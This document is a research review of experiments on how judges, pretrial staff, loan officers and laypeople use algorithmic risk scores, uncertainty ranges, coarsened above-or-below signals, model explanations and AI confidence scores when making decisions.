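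The sample was also small for this purpose. If the researchers divided participants equally among the four displays, about 75 people saw each one. With one decision per person and the evenly spread thresholds described above, a comparison of the 30% and 50% groups would miss the real difference more than a quarter of the time. If everyone who saw 30%–50% misread the range by looking only at its upper end, they would detain 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the single-number groups combined. The study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference.

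An average can also hide opposite reactions. Given a risk range of 30%–50%, a prosecutor may treat the defendant as a 50% risk, while a defence attorney may argue that the risk is 30%. If the two reactions are equally strong, the overall detention rate stays the same even though the range affected both people.

Even a participant with useful private information would have had little reason to respond to this range. If 30%–50% is a 95% interval, it is about as precise as an estimate based on observing 92 similar defendants. Suppose the private information was worth observing ten more defendants, one of whom offended. It would lower the estimate only from 40% to about 37%, so a judge who detains defendants above a 35% risk would still detain this one.

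### Other changes in how courts see risk

A similar experiment included the check that matters here, a comparison of low and high risk. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, recruited 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Two of the researchers explain the design in a podcast, Policy Research's *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don’t Add Up* (2023). Each participant read one paragraph about a man accused of stealing from a pawn shop and recommended detention, release with conditions or release without conditions. The researchers randomly varied four things:

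- the format, either a probability such as 10% or a frequency such as 1 in 10
- the framing, either the chance that the man would succeed (appear in court and avoid rearrest) or the chance that he would fail
- the level of risk, low or high
- the man's race, Black or white

Neither the format nor the framing affected the recommendations. The level of risk did, but only for the white defendant. Participants more often recommended conditions on his release when his risk was high. For the Black defendant, most participants recommended conditions whether his risk was low or high.

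The result for the white defendant is better evidence about presentation than the experiment with ranges, because participants clearly used the risk estimate and still did not respond to how it was worded. For the Black defendant, the wording had little chance to matter, since even the difference between low and high risk had no detectable effect. A range would face the same obstacle, because describing the score more accurately will not help a Black defendant if the court attaches conditions to his release whatever his score.

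Zottola and her co-author Stewart caution in the podcast that one study is not enough to settle whether presentation matters. They still prefer to describe the chance of success, partly because it avoids stigmatising language, which is a reason to change the wording even if decisions stay the same.

Earlier research found that wording affects perceived risk, but it did not measure release decisions. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that people judged a patient much more dangerous when they read "2 out of 10" instead of "20%". The researchers attributed this to frequencies calling up more frightening images. The 2023 study, which Monahan also worked on, found no such effect on recommendations. The two results are compatible because a person can feel more alarmed without changing their recommendation. A theft from a pawn shop may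 also call up less frightening images than violence by a patient.

Jurors react to format too. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Same Score, Different Message*, gave people reporting for jury duty the same score from an instrument for sexual offenders in different formats, such as a risk category or a reoffending rate. The format changed how risky the offender seemed. Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, ran an experiment that gave 103 former jurors a case in which an expert put a defendant's risk of violence at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. The jurors' average estimates ran from about 40% to 62%, depending on the format. The numerical format produced the lowest estimates, but even those were higher than the expert's. If readers replace a stated 17% with 40%, a range around the 17% describes the precision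 of a number they aren't using.

Research on ranges has had mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews experiments in which Han and colleagues gave people either a single estimate of their risk of colon cancer or a range. A range written as text raised people's worry and perceived risk, while a range drawn on a bar graph lowered both. A later experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph.

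*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization, and risk protection* (2021) reviews experiments by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges raised perceived risk and people regarded the upper limit as the most reliable figure. If pretrial professionals read ranges this way, a range of 30%–50% would affect them like a warning of 50% and lead to more detention. Rodriguez and colleagues found no sign of this, but their experiment was too small to rule it out. Much of the research on ranges also concerns laypeople thinking about dangers to themselves, who have more reason to fixate on the worst case than a judge assessing a stranger.

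### Whether one person's risk can have an interval

Some participants might reasonably ask what the range describes. A defendant will either offend or not, and researchers have long disputed whether an interval for one person means anything. The dispute began in 2007, when Hart, Michie and Cooke examined two instruments for predicting violence. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. Imrey and Dawid (2015) reproduce the figures in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent act. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless".

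Both intervals come from a standard formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of people and z is 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 41/116 and n = 116, this gives the interval from 27% to 44%. For the individual interval, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the same p and set n to 1.

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) defended asking how precise instruments built on groups are in the individual case, because people use them to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. But this calculation does not answer that question. Imrey and Dawid show what it implies for another instrument, the Static-99, where 13% of the people in the lowest category reoffended.

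| People in the sample | Number who reoffended | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 107 (real data) | 14 | 8% to 21% |
| 100,000 (hypothetical) | 13,000 | 12.8% to 13.2% |
| 10 (impossible) | 1.3 | 3% to 44% |
| 1 (impossible) | 0.13 | 0% to 84% |

A real sample of one person contains either no reoffenders or one, not 0.13 of one. The formula gives an interval of 0% to 79% if the person does not reoffend and 21% to 100% if they do. If the true risk is 20%, only the first interval contains it, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

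A better formula would not solve the problem, because the data contain no information about how risk varies within a category. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If a researcher draws two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. However many people the researcher follows, the data will not show which population they came from, as long as each person contributes only one outcome.

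Researchers could tell the populations apart if they could observe each person's outcome repeatedly. Over five observations, people in the second population would have the same outcome every time, while most people in the first would have a mixture. Doctors can observe repeated outcomes in patients with migraines or epileptic seizures, but courts cannot release a defendant five times to compare the results.

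Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish an individual risk, which would belong to this person alone, from an individualized risk, which is the average among people who share the person's recorded characteristics. An instrument estimates the individualized risk. The interval around that estimate is meaningful. More data will narrow it, and better use of the existing data can too. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated each category's interval separately, although reoffending rises steadily from one category to the next. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a model that used this trend, the fifth category's interval narrowed to between 27% and 35%. The instrument now had five distinguishable levels of risk by Hart, Michie and Cooke's overlap test, up from the three they had found.

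Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, illustrates how group data guide a single decision. Two sisters bet on pennies drawn from jars, using tickets that pay a dollar if the penny comes from the Denver mint. In 111 draws from one jar, 19 pennies came from Denver. One sister, who knows only this, will buy a ticket for less than 17 cents and sell one for more. She is unsure of the exact proportion, but she bets according to her best single estimate. Her sister has also heard that the proportion changes steadily from jar to jar, and she puts it between 16% and 24%. She will gladly pay 17 cents because this extra knowledge has raised her best estimate.

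In the courtroom, the decision threshold is the equivalent of the price. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, point out that if the threshold lies outside the group's interval, knowing the true rate would very probably not change the decision. If it lies inside, the decision may well be wrong, but choosing according to the best estimate is still sensible.

The critics are right about the mathematics, but an interval from one instrument still leaves out some reasons for doubt about a particular person. Different models can disagree about the same person, as Imrey and Dawid acknowledge. An instrument can also go out of date or fail in a community unlike the one where its developers built it. An interval will also tend to be too narrow if the developers calculate it from the same data they used to choose the instrument's questions.

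The dispute also affects how a range should be worded. An experiment with ranges should use wording such as "Among people with this score, between 30% and 50% miss court," which describes what the instrument's developers have estimated. "This defendant's risk is between 30% and 50%" sounds like a claim about hidden differences between defendants, which cannot be inferred from the data. An experiment that used this wording may measure confusion about what the range means.

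### How to tell neglect from indifference

People neglect uncertainty when they fail to use it even though it should change what they do, whereas people who are indifferent to it have noticed it and correctly see no reason to act on it. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs some cases in which the width of the range matters and some in which it doesn't.

An experiment could first show pretrial professionals single risk estimates of 20%, 40% and 60%, to confirm that they use the number at all and to find roughly where each person's threshold lies. It could then show them two ranges with the same midpoint, such as 35%–45% and 20%–60%, in three different tasks.

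| Task | Someone who neglects width | Someone who uses width well |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now, knowing only the score | Treats both ranges alike | Treats both ranges alike |
| Decide after receiving new evidence | Changes the estimate equally for both | Changes it more for the wide range |
| Decide now or pay for more information | Pays equally often for both | Pays more often when new information could change the decision |

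Only the second and third tasks can reveal neglect. For the second, the researchers would have to state how much weight the new evidence deserves. For example, they could tell participants to treat a favourable interview as equivalent to ten more cases with one offence among them. If the ranges are 95% intervals, the interview would lower the estimate from 40% to about 31% for the range 20%–60%, but only to about 39% for 35%–45%. A participant who detains defendants whose risk is above 35% should then release the defendant with the wider range and detain the one with the narrower range.

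In the third task, requesting more information should have a realistic drawback, such as the defendant spending another day in jail while an officer checks their address. If participants never request it, the researchers should reduce the drawback before concluding that participants ignored the range, since they may have thought the information wasn't worth it.

Asking participants for their own estimate of the risk would show whether they had taken the midpoint or the upper end of the range. The experiment would also need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in detention rates near 50%, researchers would need about 390 participants in each group if everyone made one decision. They could recruit fewer if they gave each person several cases.

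Some participants should decide under time pressure, because an initial hearing lasts only about one to five minutes, according to Zottola. Bancilhon, Ottley and Jordan (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Plea*, found that a time limit can change the effect of showing uncertainty. They asked members of the public to imagine choosing between a plea bargain and a trial, and showed them either the average trial sentence or the spread of possible sentences. Without a time limit, showing the spread made no significant difference. With a limit of 17 seconds, participants who read about the spread in words chose better than those who saw only the average or a chart. These were laypeople making a defendant's choice, so the result may not carry over to judges, but it is a reason to test a written range under time pressure.

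## Exact probabilities against coarse signals: experiments with loan officers

Unlike adding a range, coarsening a score into a category gives the decision-maker less information, since anyone who has the exact score can work out the category. Yet in an experiment, experienced loan staff made better decisions when they saw the category than when they saw the exact score.

### Five versions of the same model

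For *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years in lending. Each judged 60 real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. Each application showed the loan and repayment amounts, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three external credit scores. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who later paid on time or refusing someone who did not. Home Credit had approved all these applicants, so the researchers knew how every loan turned out.

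The first ten decisions were practice. The other fifty came in five blocks of ten, in random order. In one block participants had only the application. In another they also saw a model's estimate of the probability that the applicant would pay on time. In the remaining three they saw only whether that probability was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The researchers had trained the model on about 300,000 past applicants, and they told participants that it used everything in the application.

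| Shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and unaided professionals did barely better. Approving every applicant the model put above 50% and rejecting the rest would have been right 82% of the time. Seeing the exact probability raised the professionals' accuracy by 2 points over seeing the application alone, a difference that could be chance. Seeing the 50% signal instead raised it by 6 points, closing about a third of the gap between their accuracy with the exact probability and 82%.

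Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted in their registered plan that the 50% signal would do best. A wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost participants the same, so 50% was also their decision threshold. Signals at the other two cut-offs did no better than the application alone, so simplicity alone cannot explain the result.

The estimated 4-point advantage over the exact probability is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 7 points, and the estimate falls to 2.9 points when the researchers adjust for which applications each condition happened to include. Participants also decided faster with the 50% signal, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about three seconds (7%) less than with the exact probability. Accuracy improved mostly because participants approved creditworthy people they would otherwise have refused.

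### What the officers wanted, and who gained

At the end, the 149 participants chose which kind of help they would like. The exact probability was chosen by 69, and 45 chose a signal showing only whether the probability was above or below a cut-off they set themselves. The other 35 chose no model at all. Their choices only loosely matched how well they had done with each kind of help. Among people who had done best with a coarse signal, half asked for the exact probability and 31% for a coarse signal. Many also set their preferred cut-off above 50%, perhaps because lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants.

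Participants who chose a coarse signal were willing to give up 3.8 cents per case for it. Dreyfuss and Hoong take this as evidence of real demand, but six extra correct decisions in a hundred, at 10 cents each, are worth only 0.6 cents per case. Participants either greatly overestimated how much the signal helped them or valued not having to interpret a number.

The gains also varied between people. Men and women were about equally accurate with the application alone, but the 50% signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Judging by the standard errors for the whole sample, a difference that large is probably real. Compared with the exact probability, the signal raised accuracy by 4.8 points for men and 1.4 for women, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Less experienced staff were 8 points less accurate than their colleagues with the application alone,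 and the model closed about half of that gap.

The benefit of the signal also varied with how much participants thought they knew beyond the model. Those who thought they knew little that the model did not gained 7.4 points from the 50% signal over the application alone, compared with 4.2 points for those who thought they knew more. The first group's belief was accurate, since no participant in this experiment had useful knowledge that the model lacked.

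### Why less information can help

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never decide better without the exact probability, but these participants combined it imperfectly. The model's probability already reflected the applicant's income, job and credit scores, so the best policy was to approve everyone above 50% and ignore their own reading of the application. Participants instead treated their own reading as a second opinion, in effect counting the same facts twice. Economists call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

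The researchers could observe this because in most cases participants stated their own estimate before they saw the model's output. They then stated a final estimate and made the decision. Most people approved when their final estimate was above 50% and refused when it was below, so the errors arose while they were forming the estimate, not when they acted on it.

A simplified example shows how coarsening can correct such errors. Suppose an officer's final estimate is always halfway between their own estimate and the model's, and they put an applicant's chance of repayment at 30% after reading the application. The officer knows that the model's probabilities are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, all equally common. The probabilities above 50% average 75%, so on seeing "above 50%" the officer arrives at (30 + 75)/2 = 52.5%.

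| Model's probability | Officer's estimate with the exact number | Decision | Officer's estimate with "above 50%" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 42.5% | Refuse | 52.5% | Approve |
| 65% | 47.5% | Refuse | 52.5% | Approve |
| 75% | 52.5% | Approve | 52.5% | Approve |
| 85% | 57.5% | Approve | 52.5% | Approve |
| 95% | 62.5% | Approve | 52.5% | Approve |

An ideal reasoner would approve all five applicants. With exact numbers, the officer rejects the applicants at 55% and 65%. Dreyfuss and Hoong call a set of scores on which the officer and the ideal reasoner disagree a disagreement region. The coarse signal pools those two applicants with three whom the officer would approve anyway, and the group's average is above the officer's threshold, so the officer approves all five. The officer's accuracy on these five scores rises from 67% to 75%, the highest possible.

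The cut-off has to be in the right place. If it were 70%, the applicants at 55% and 65% would share a label with much weaker ones. The scores below 70% average 35%, so the officer would estimate 32.5% and refuse both applicants again. If it were 30%, the scores above it would average 65%, so the officer would estimate 47.5% and refuse even the applicant at 95%.

Pooling can also reduce accuracy. An officer whose own estimate is 20% approves the applicants at 85% and 95% when given exact numbers. Given only "above 50%", the same officer arrives at 47.5% and refuses all five, so accuracy falls from 57% to 25%. An officer who strongly disagrees with the model can be persuaded by an exact 95% but not by "above 50%". Coarsening therefore helps only if mild disagreement is much more common than strong disagreement, which is plausible when the officer's and the model's estimates are based on the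 same application. In the experiment, participants tended to follow the 50% signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own judgment outside that range.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the officer's own estimate in each case, some single cut-off would always beat the exact probability for an officer who updates wrongly. For the officer whose own estimate is 20%, a cut-off of 70% would work. The three scores above it average 85%, which raises the officer's estimate to 52.5%, so the officer approves three applicants instead of two.

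In practice the designer does not know what the officer thinks of each application. The proposed rule is to put the cut-off where someone who had only the model's probability would switch from refusing to approving, which was 50% in this experiment. This is close to the best choice if small shifts in the cut-off hardly change who follows the signal, and if the cases in which people follow it are much like the rest.

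A lender could also fit the cut-off to each officer. The researchers used participants' past decisions to estimate how much weight each participant gave the model. They calculated that 55% of participants should keep the 50% cut-off, 30% should get a 70% cut-off and 15% should get a 30% cut-off, and predicted a further gain of 2.5 points. That figure comes from a simulation based on about ten decisions per person in each condition. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment with 200 to 300 loan staff to test the prediction, but their registry entry gives no results.

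### When the officer knows something the model does not

The main limit of the experiment is that its participants lacked the useful private information that many real loan officers have. Suppose an officer phones the employers of two applicants and learns that both applicants face redundancy. If such news is four times as common among people who will miss payments as among people who will pay on time, whatever the model's estimate, the officer should divide each applicant's odds of repayment by four.

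- For an applicant at 52%, the odds fall from 1.08 to 0.27, a probability of 21%.
- For an applicant at 95%, the odds fall from 19 to 4.75, a probability of 83%.

With a 50% threshold, the officer should refuse the applicant scored at 52% and approve the one scored at 95%. But if the screen shows "above 50%" for both, the officer has to treat them alike. If scores above the cut-off average 75%, the phone call lowers the odds of repayment from 3 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. An officer who reasons perfectly will then refuse both applicants, even though the one scored at 95% still has an 83% chance of repaying after the call.

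When officers have no information beyond the model's, the lender would do better without them, since following the model would have been right 82% of the time and participants with the best signal reached 74%. When officers do know something more, the above-or-below signal hides what they need to make use of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that lenders often cannot remove the officer, because they remain liable for the loan and must be able to defend a refusal under fair-lending law. They also expect models to incorporate more and more of what officers know. These are good reasons to coarsen the signal when the human is there mainly to take responsibility, but not when the human is there to catch the model's errors, as the EU's AI Act intends, because the above-or-below signal raises accuracy by getting people to follow the model more closely.

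*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) formalizes this trade-off. Coarsening information for someone who updates wrongly can achieve the best possible outcome only if the categories are both safe and lossless. Safe categories lead the person to the right action despite the bias, and lossless ones keep the full value of the original information. In the example above, "above 50%" is safe for the officer whose own estimate is 30% but not for the one whose estimate is 20%. It is lossless only until the officer makes a phone call. Braghieri also shows that coarsening is least able to repair biased updating in the decisions where information is most valuable.

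Coarsening the probabilities gave no advantage in an experiment where people could find information the model lacked. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the model, GPT-4o, could not. In one condition, participants saw the model's exact probability that a statement was true. Another condition, called Stoplight, grouped the probabilities into three bands, with cut-offs at 40% and 68%, and showed only the band's average, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. Accuracy was 72.3% with exact probabilities, 72.5% with the three bands and 68.9% with no information from the model.

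These participants also gave the model too little weight. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own findings, and hardly at all to distrust of the model. But when the model gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, which is no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time.

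Replacing exact probabilities with three bands barely reduced people's accuracy because, within each band, accuracy rose or fell roughly linearly with the model's probability. When the relationship is linear, accuracy at the band's average probability equals the average accuracy across the band, so showing only the average loses nothing. The bands also kept a middle category for cases where the model was unsure, so participants could still tell when their own research was worth more. A single cut-off at 50% removes that category. The two experiments also differed in that one used professionals and loans and the other used laypeople and encyclopaedia facts, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from private information. Neither experiment tested three bands on professionals who had met the person they were assessing.

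### Showing the model's reasons

An above-or-below signal improves decisions by making people override less. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on real loan applications that found a way to make the overrides themselves better. Human evaluators assessed applications together with an algorithm, with either limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without seeing the algorithm's reasons. Humans and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the benefit varied across the four situations.

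In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The benefit came from the fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Showing the reasons did not substantially increase overrides, but it made them more selective. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, and risky approvals did not rise significantly. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

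The cue that helped evaluators was self-contradiction, the researchers' term for cases where the factors an algorithm highlights do not fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusal while most of the factors it lists favour the applicant. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm in such cases, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision. Contradictory reasons worked as a rough uncertainty estimate for a single applicant, although no screen presented them as one. They also give the evaluator something to check, which a probability near 50% does not.

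The experiment varied whether evaluators saw the reasons, but the contradictions arose from the cases themselves. The algorithm may also be weak in contradictory cases for other reasons. A direct warning that the algorithm was unsure might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar pattern from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made much better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. This fits the idea that explanations help people who have something to compare them with. But the two papers share two authors and a very similar design, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

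Explanations can also lead people to override a model for reasons other than accuracy. In Chan's experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used a model's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the model penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Like the Virginia judges who spared young defendants with high scores, the participants who overrode the model may have believed its predictions but objected to acting on them.

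### A slider for adjusting the recommendation

Lenders may also have useful knowledge but no easy way to apply it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of making a credit model easier to override without changing its output. The 428 lenders in the trial were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, which scores customers from 0 to 100 with a neural network and recommends their credit limits. Before the trial, the recommended limit appeared as a single fixed number, and many lenders needed it to document a loan for their own approval process.

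At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider, initially set to the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw no change. Neither group knew it was in an experiment, and the researchers followed both until February 2019.

The slider led lenders to deviate further from the recommended limit. Before they had it, actual lending already differed from the limit by 62% on average, above or below it. This deviation grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Total credit did not grow faster in the slider group, whose lenders made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. They also moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

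On average, the customers of lenders with the slider later paid more promptly and earned better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque borrowers, meaning private companies with no public accounts and no presence on social media. Lenders with and without the slider did equally well with public companies and with private ones that had social media accounts, presumably because the model had enough information about them.

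A model also has the least evidence about opaque borrowers. Lenders with the slider departed furthest from the recommendation for these companies, and doing so helped. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which private knowledge counts for more when a score is based on few cases. These lenders could see that a company published no accounts, so they did not need an interval to know where the model was weak. An uncertainty estimate would add more where thin data are harder to notice, such as when an applicant's file looks complete but the applicant resembles few past borrowers.

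Lenders also departed from the model for customers whom competitors were pursuing. Credit risk for these customers turned out worse with the slider than without it, but sales grew more. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly accepted risk to win business, which the model did not take into account.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Credit2B did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Three months is a short time to judge credit risk, and one measure of success was the customer's later score from the same model the lenders were overriding. The trial is also weak evidence about consumer loans, because suppliers deal with their customers often and may learn more about them than a bank would.

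### An unreported test of certainty scores

None of these lending experiments showed people a separate statement of the model's certainty. Schauer and Schnurr (2025) registered an experiment that would, in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*. They planned to recruit 600 Americans online and have them rate applicants' credit as poor, standard or good, with the help of a model that is right about 71% of the time. A quarter of the participants would see only the model's recommendation, and the rest would also see an explanation, a certainty score or both.

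The explanation shows how much each fact about the applicant pushed the prediction up or down. The certainty score comes from running the same neural network many times with random parts switched off. If the predictions hardly change, the score is high. The researchers chose some applicants with high certainty scores and others with low ones, to check whether participants depart from the model's recommendation more often when its certainty is low. Participants could delegate the last six decisions to the model.

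They planned to finish collecting data by mid-June 2025. As of early December 2026, the registry lists no results, and the study does not appear to have been published elsewhere. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about loan officers who can make further enquiries, because the participants are laypeople who see only six facts about each applicant.

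## Confidence scores beside predictions about people, and whether calibration matters

Most experiments on confidence scores have used laypeople, who can judge dozens of strangers in half an hour from a few recorded facts. These participants tend to rely more on predictions with high confidence scores, but this has not reliably improved their decisions.

### Following confident advice without becoming more accurate

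Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to predict whether strangers in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each stranger, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many in ten people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's, gaining 5 cents if the final answer was right and losing 2 cents if it was wrong. Half the participants also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

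Participants who saw no confidence score switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the score switched much more often than the others when it was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. They therefore used the score roughly as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of participants who never saw it.

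Zhang and colleagues suggest that the people and the model made mistakes about the same strangers. On average, participants were right 65% of the time by themselves and the model was right 75% of the time. Suppose that in 100 cases the answers overlapped like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant right** | 62 | 3 |
| **Participant wrong** | 13 | 22 |

The participant and the model disagree in 16 cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 78 answers right, only three more than someone who copied the model every time. In the 22 cases where both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the participant could not get the right answer by using a confidence score to choose between them.

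Now suppose that the accuracies are the same but the mistakes mostly differ, so that both are right in 45 cases, only the model in 30, only the participant in 20, and neither in 5. Always choosing correctly between the two would then give 95 right answers. The confidence score can help much more here, but no one could tell the two situations apart from the accuracies alone.

The overlap also explains why low confidence was not a good reason to override the model. When the model and a participant give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the model's accuracy minus the participant's equals the share of cases that only the model gets right minus the share that only the participant gets right. In this experiment, participants were on average less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, even when it was close to guessing. The model was therefore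 right more often than they were when they disagreed, whatever its confidence. Without some other sign that they were right, their best policy was to follow it every time.

The score led participants to follow the model more when its confidence was high, which was the correct response. But these were mostly easy cases in which they already agreed with the model, so following it more changed few of their answers.

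Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants useful private information by removing marital status from the model's data and telling these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference, probably because marital status was of so little use. Without it, the model's accuracy in a separate test fell only from 84% to 83%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people with more useful private information, such as a loan officer who has phoned an applicant's employer.

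### A larger experiment with a small gain

A later experiment did find a benefit. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) recruited 445 people online and gave each of them 40 cases from one of three datasets:

- *Census*, in which they predicted a person's income level
- *German Credit*, in which they judged a person's credit risk
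- *Student Performance*, in which they predicted whether a student would pass a course

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without a model, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. The model was right in 88% of the census cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

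Participants were least accurate without the model, more accurate with its prediction, and most accurate with both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate. Judging by the test statistics, the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, and the uncertainty estimate added another 0.27. The second gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence in their answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty estimate.

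Only two of the 150 participants who saw just the model's prediction did better than the model, compared with seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty, a difference that could be due to chance. Because so few people beat the model, the uncertainty estimate may have helped largely by leading participants to accept correct predictions, though overall accuracy cannot separate this effect from that of catching errors.

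*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern outside assessments of people. Its 201 participants identified plants and animals in photographs and were right 36% of the time unaided. They were right 52% of the time with the model's ranked suggestions and 57% when they also saw its probabilities, but the model's top suggestion was right 59% of the time.

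Sample size is a likely reason that the larger experiment found a gain in accuracy when the 2020 one did not. In 2020, 36 people saw confidence scores and 36 did not. If the true benefit was 0.27 standard deviations, a comparison of groups that small would detect it only about one time in five.

The cases also differed. Zhang and colleagues chose equal numbers from each band of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw an unusually large share of doubtful cases. Marusich and colleagues chose cases on which the model had its typical accuracy, so their participants probably had more confident, correct predictions to accept. Those participants also saw the prediction before answering, whereas participants in the 2020 experiment answered first and had to change their answer to accept a prediction that differed from it.

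Marusich and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains some of the mixed results in earlier research. It probably does not explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because their model's probabilities matched the outcomes very well when they checked.

The estimates in the larger experiment were also better tested than a court or bank could expect. The researchers produced each one by making 100 slightly altered copies of a person's record and measuring how much the model's probability varied among them. They used the true outcomes to compare methods and to check the estimates before showing them to anyone. They warn that their procedure is not meant for real use, where nobody knows the outcome in advance. The procedure also measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in the record, which is different from how much equally good models would disagree.

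A second experiment, with 600 new participants and the same datasets, compared ways of showing uncertainty. Some participants saw a single probability, and others saw a spread of probabilities, drawn as a needle on a dial or as a pattern of dots. The researchers expected the spread to help more than the single probability, especially when drawn as dots. They found no meaningful difference in accuracy, but participants had little reason to act on the spread, since they had the same facts as the model and had to answer immediately.

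### How AI confidence changes people's confidence in themselves

To use a confidence score well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right. That comparison becomes less useful if their confidence follows the model's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested for this effect in 270 people who predicted strangers' incomes. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and reported how sure they were each time. The AI was right in 80% of its cases and had an average confidence of 80.4%.

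Participants' average self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with it, and afterwards remained closer to it than at the start. Participants whose confidence started below the AI's tended to become more confident, and some whose confidence started above it became less confident. This happened even when participants only watched the AI make the final decisions. Telling them after every case whether they had been right weakened the effect.

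Participants' accuracy averaged about 64% over the whole experiment and did not change with their confidence. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship nearly disappeared during and after that work.

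A confident AI may therefore make people less willing to accept its advice. Among participants who received advice and made the final decision, those whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Li and colleagues attribute this to unjustified self-confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that for each extra point of confidence people had in their own answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation were 42% lower.

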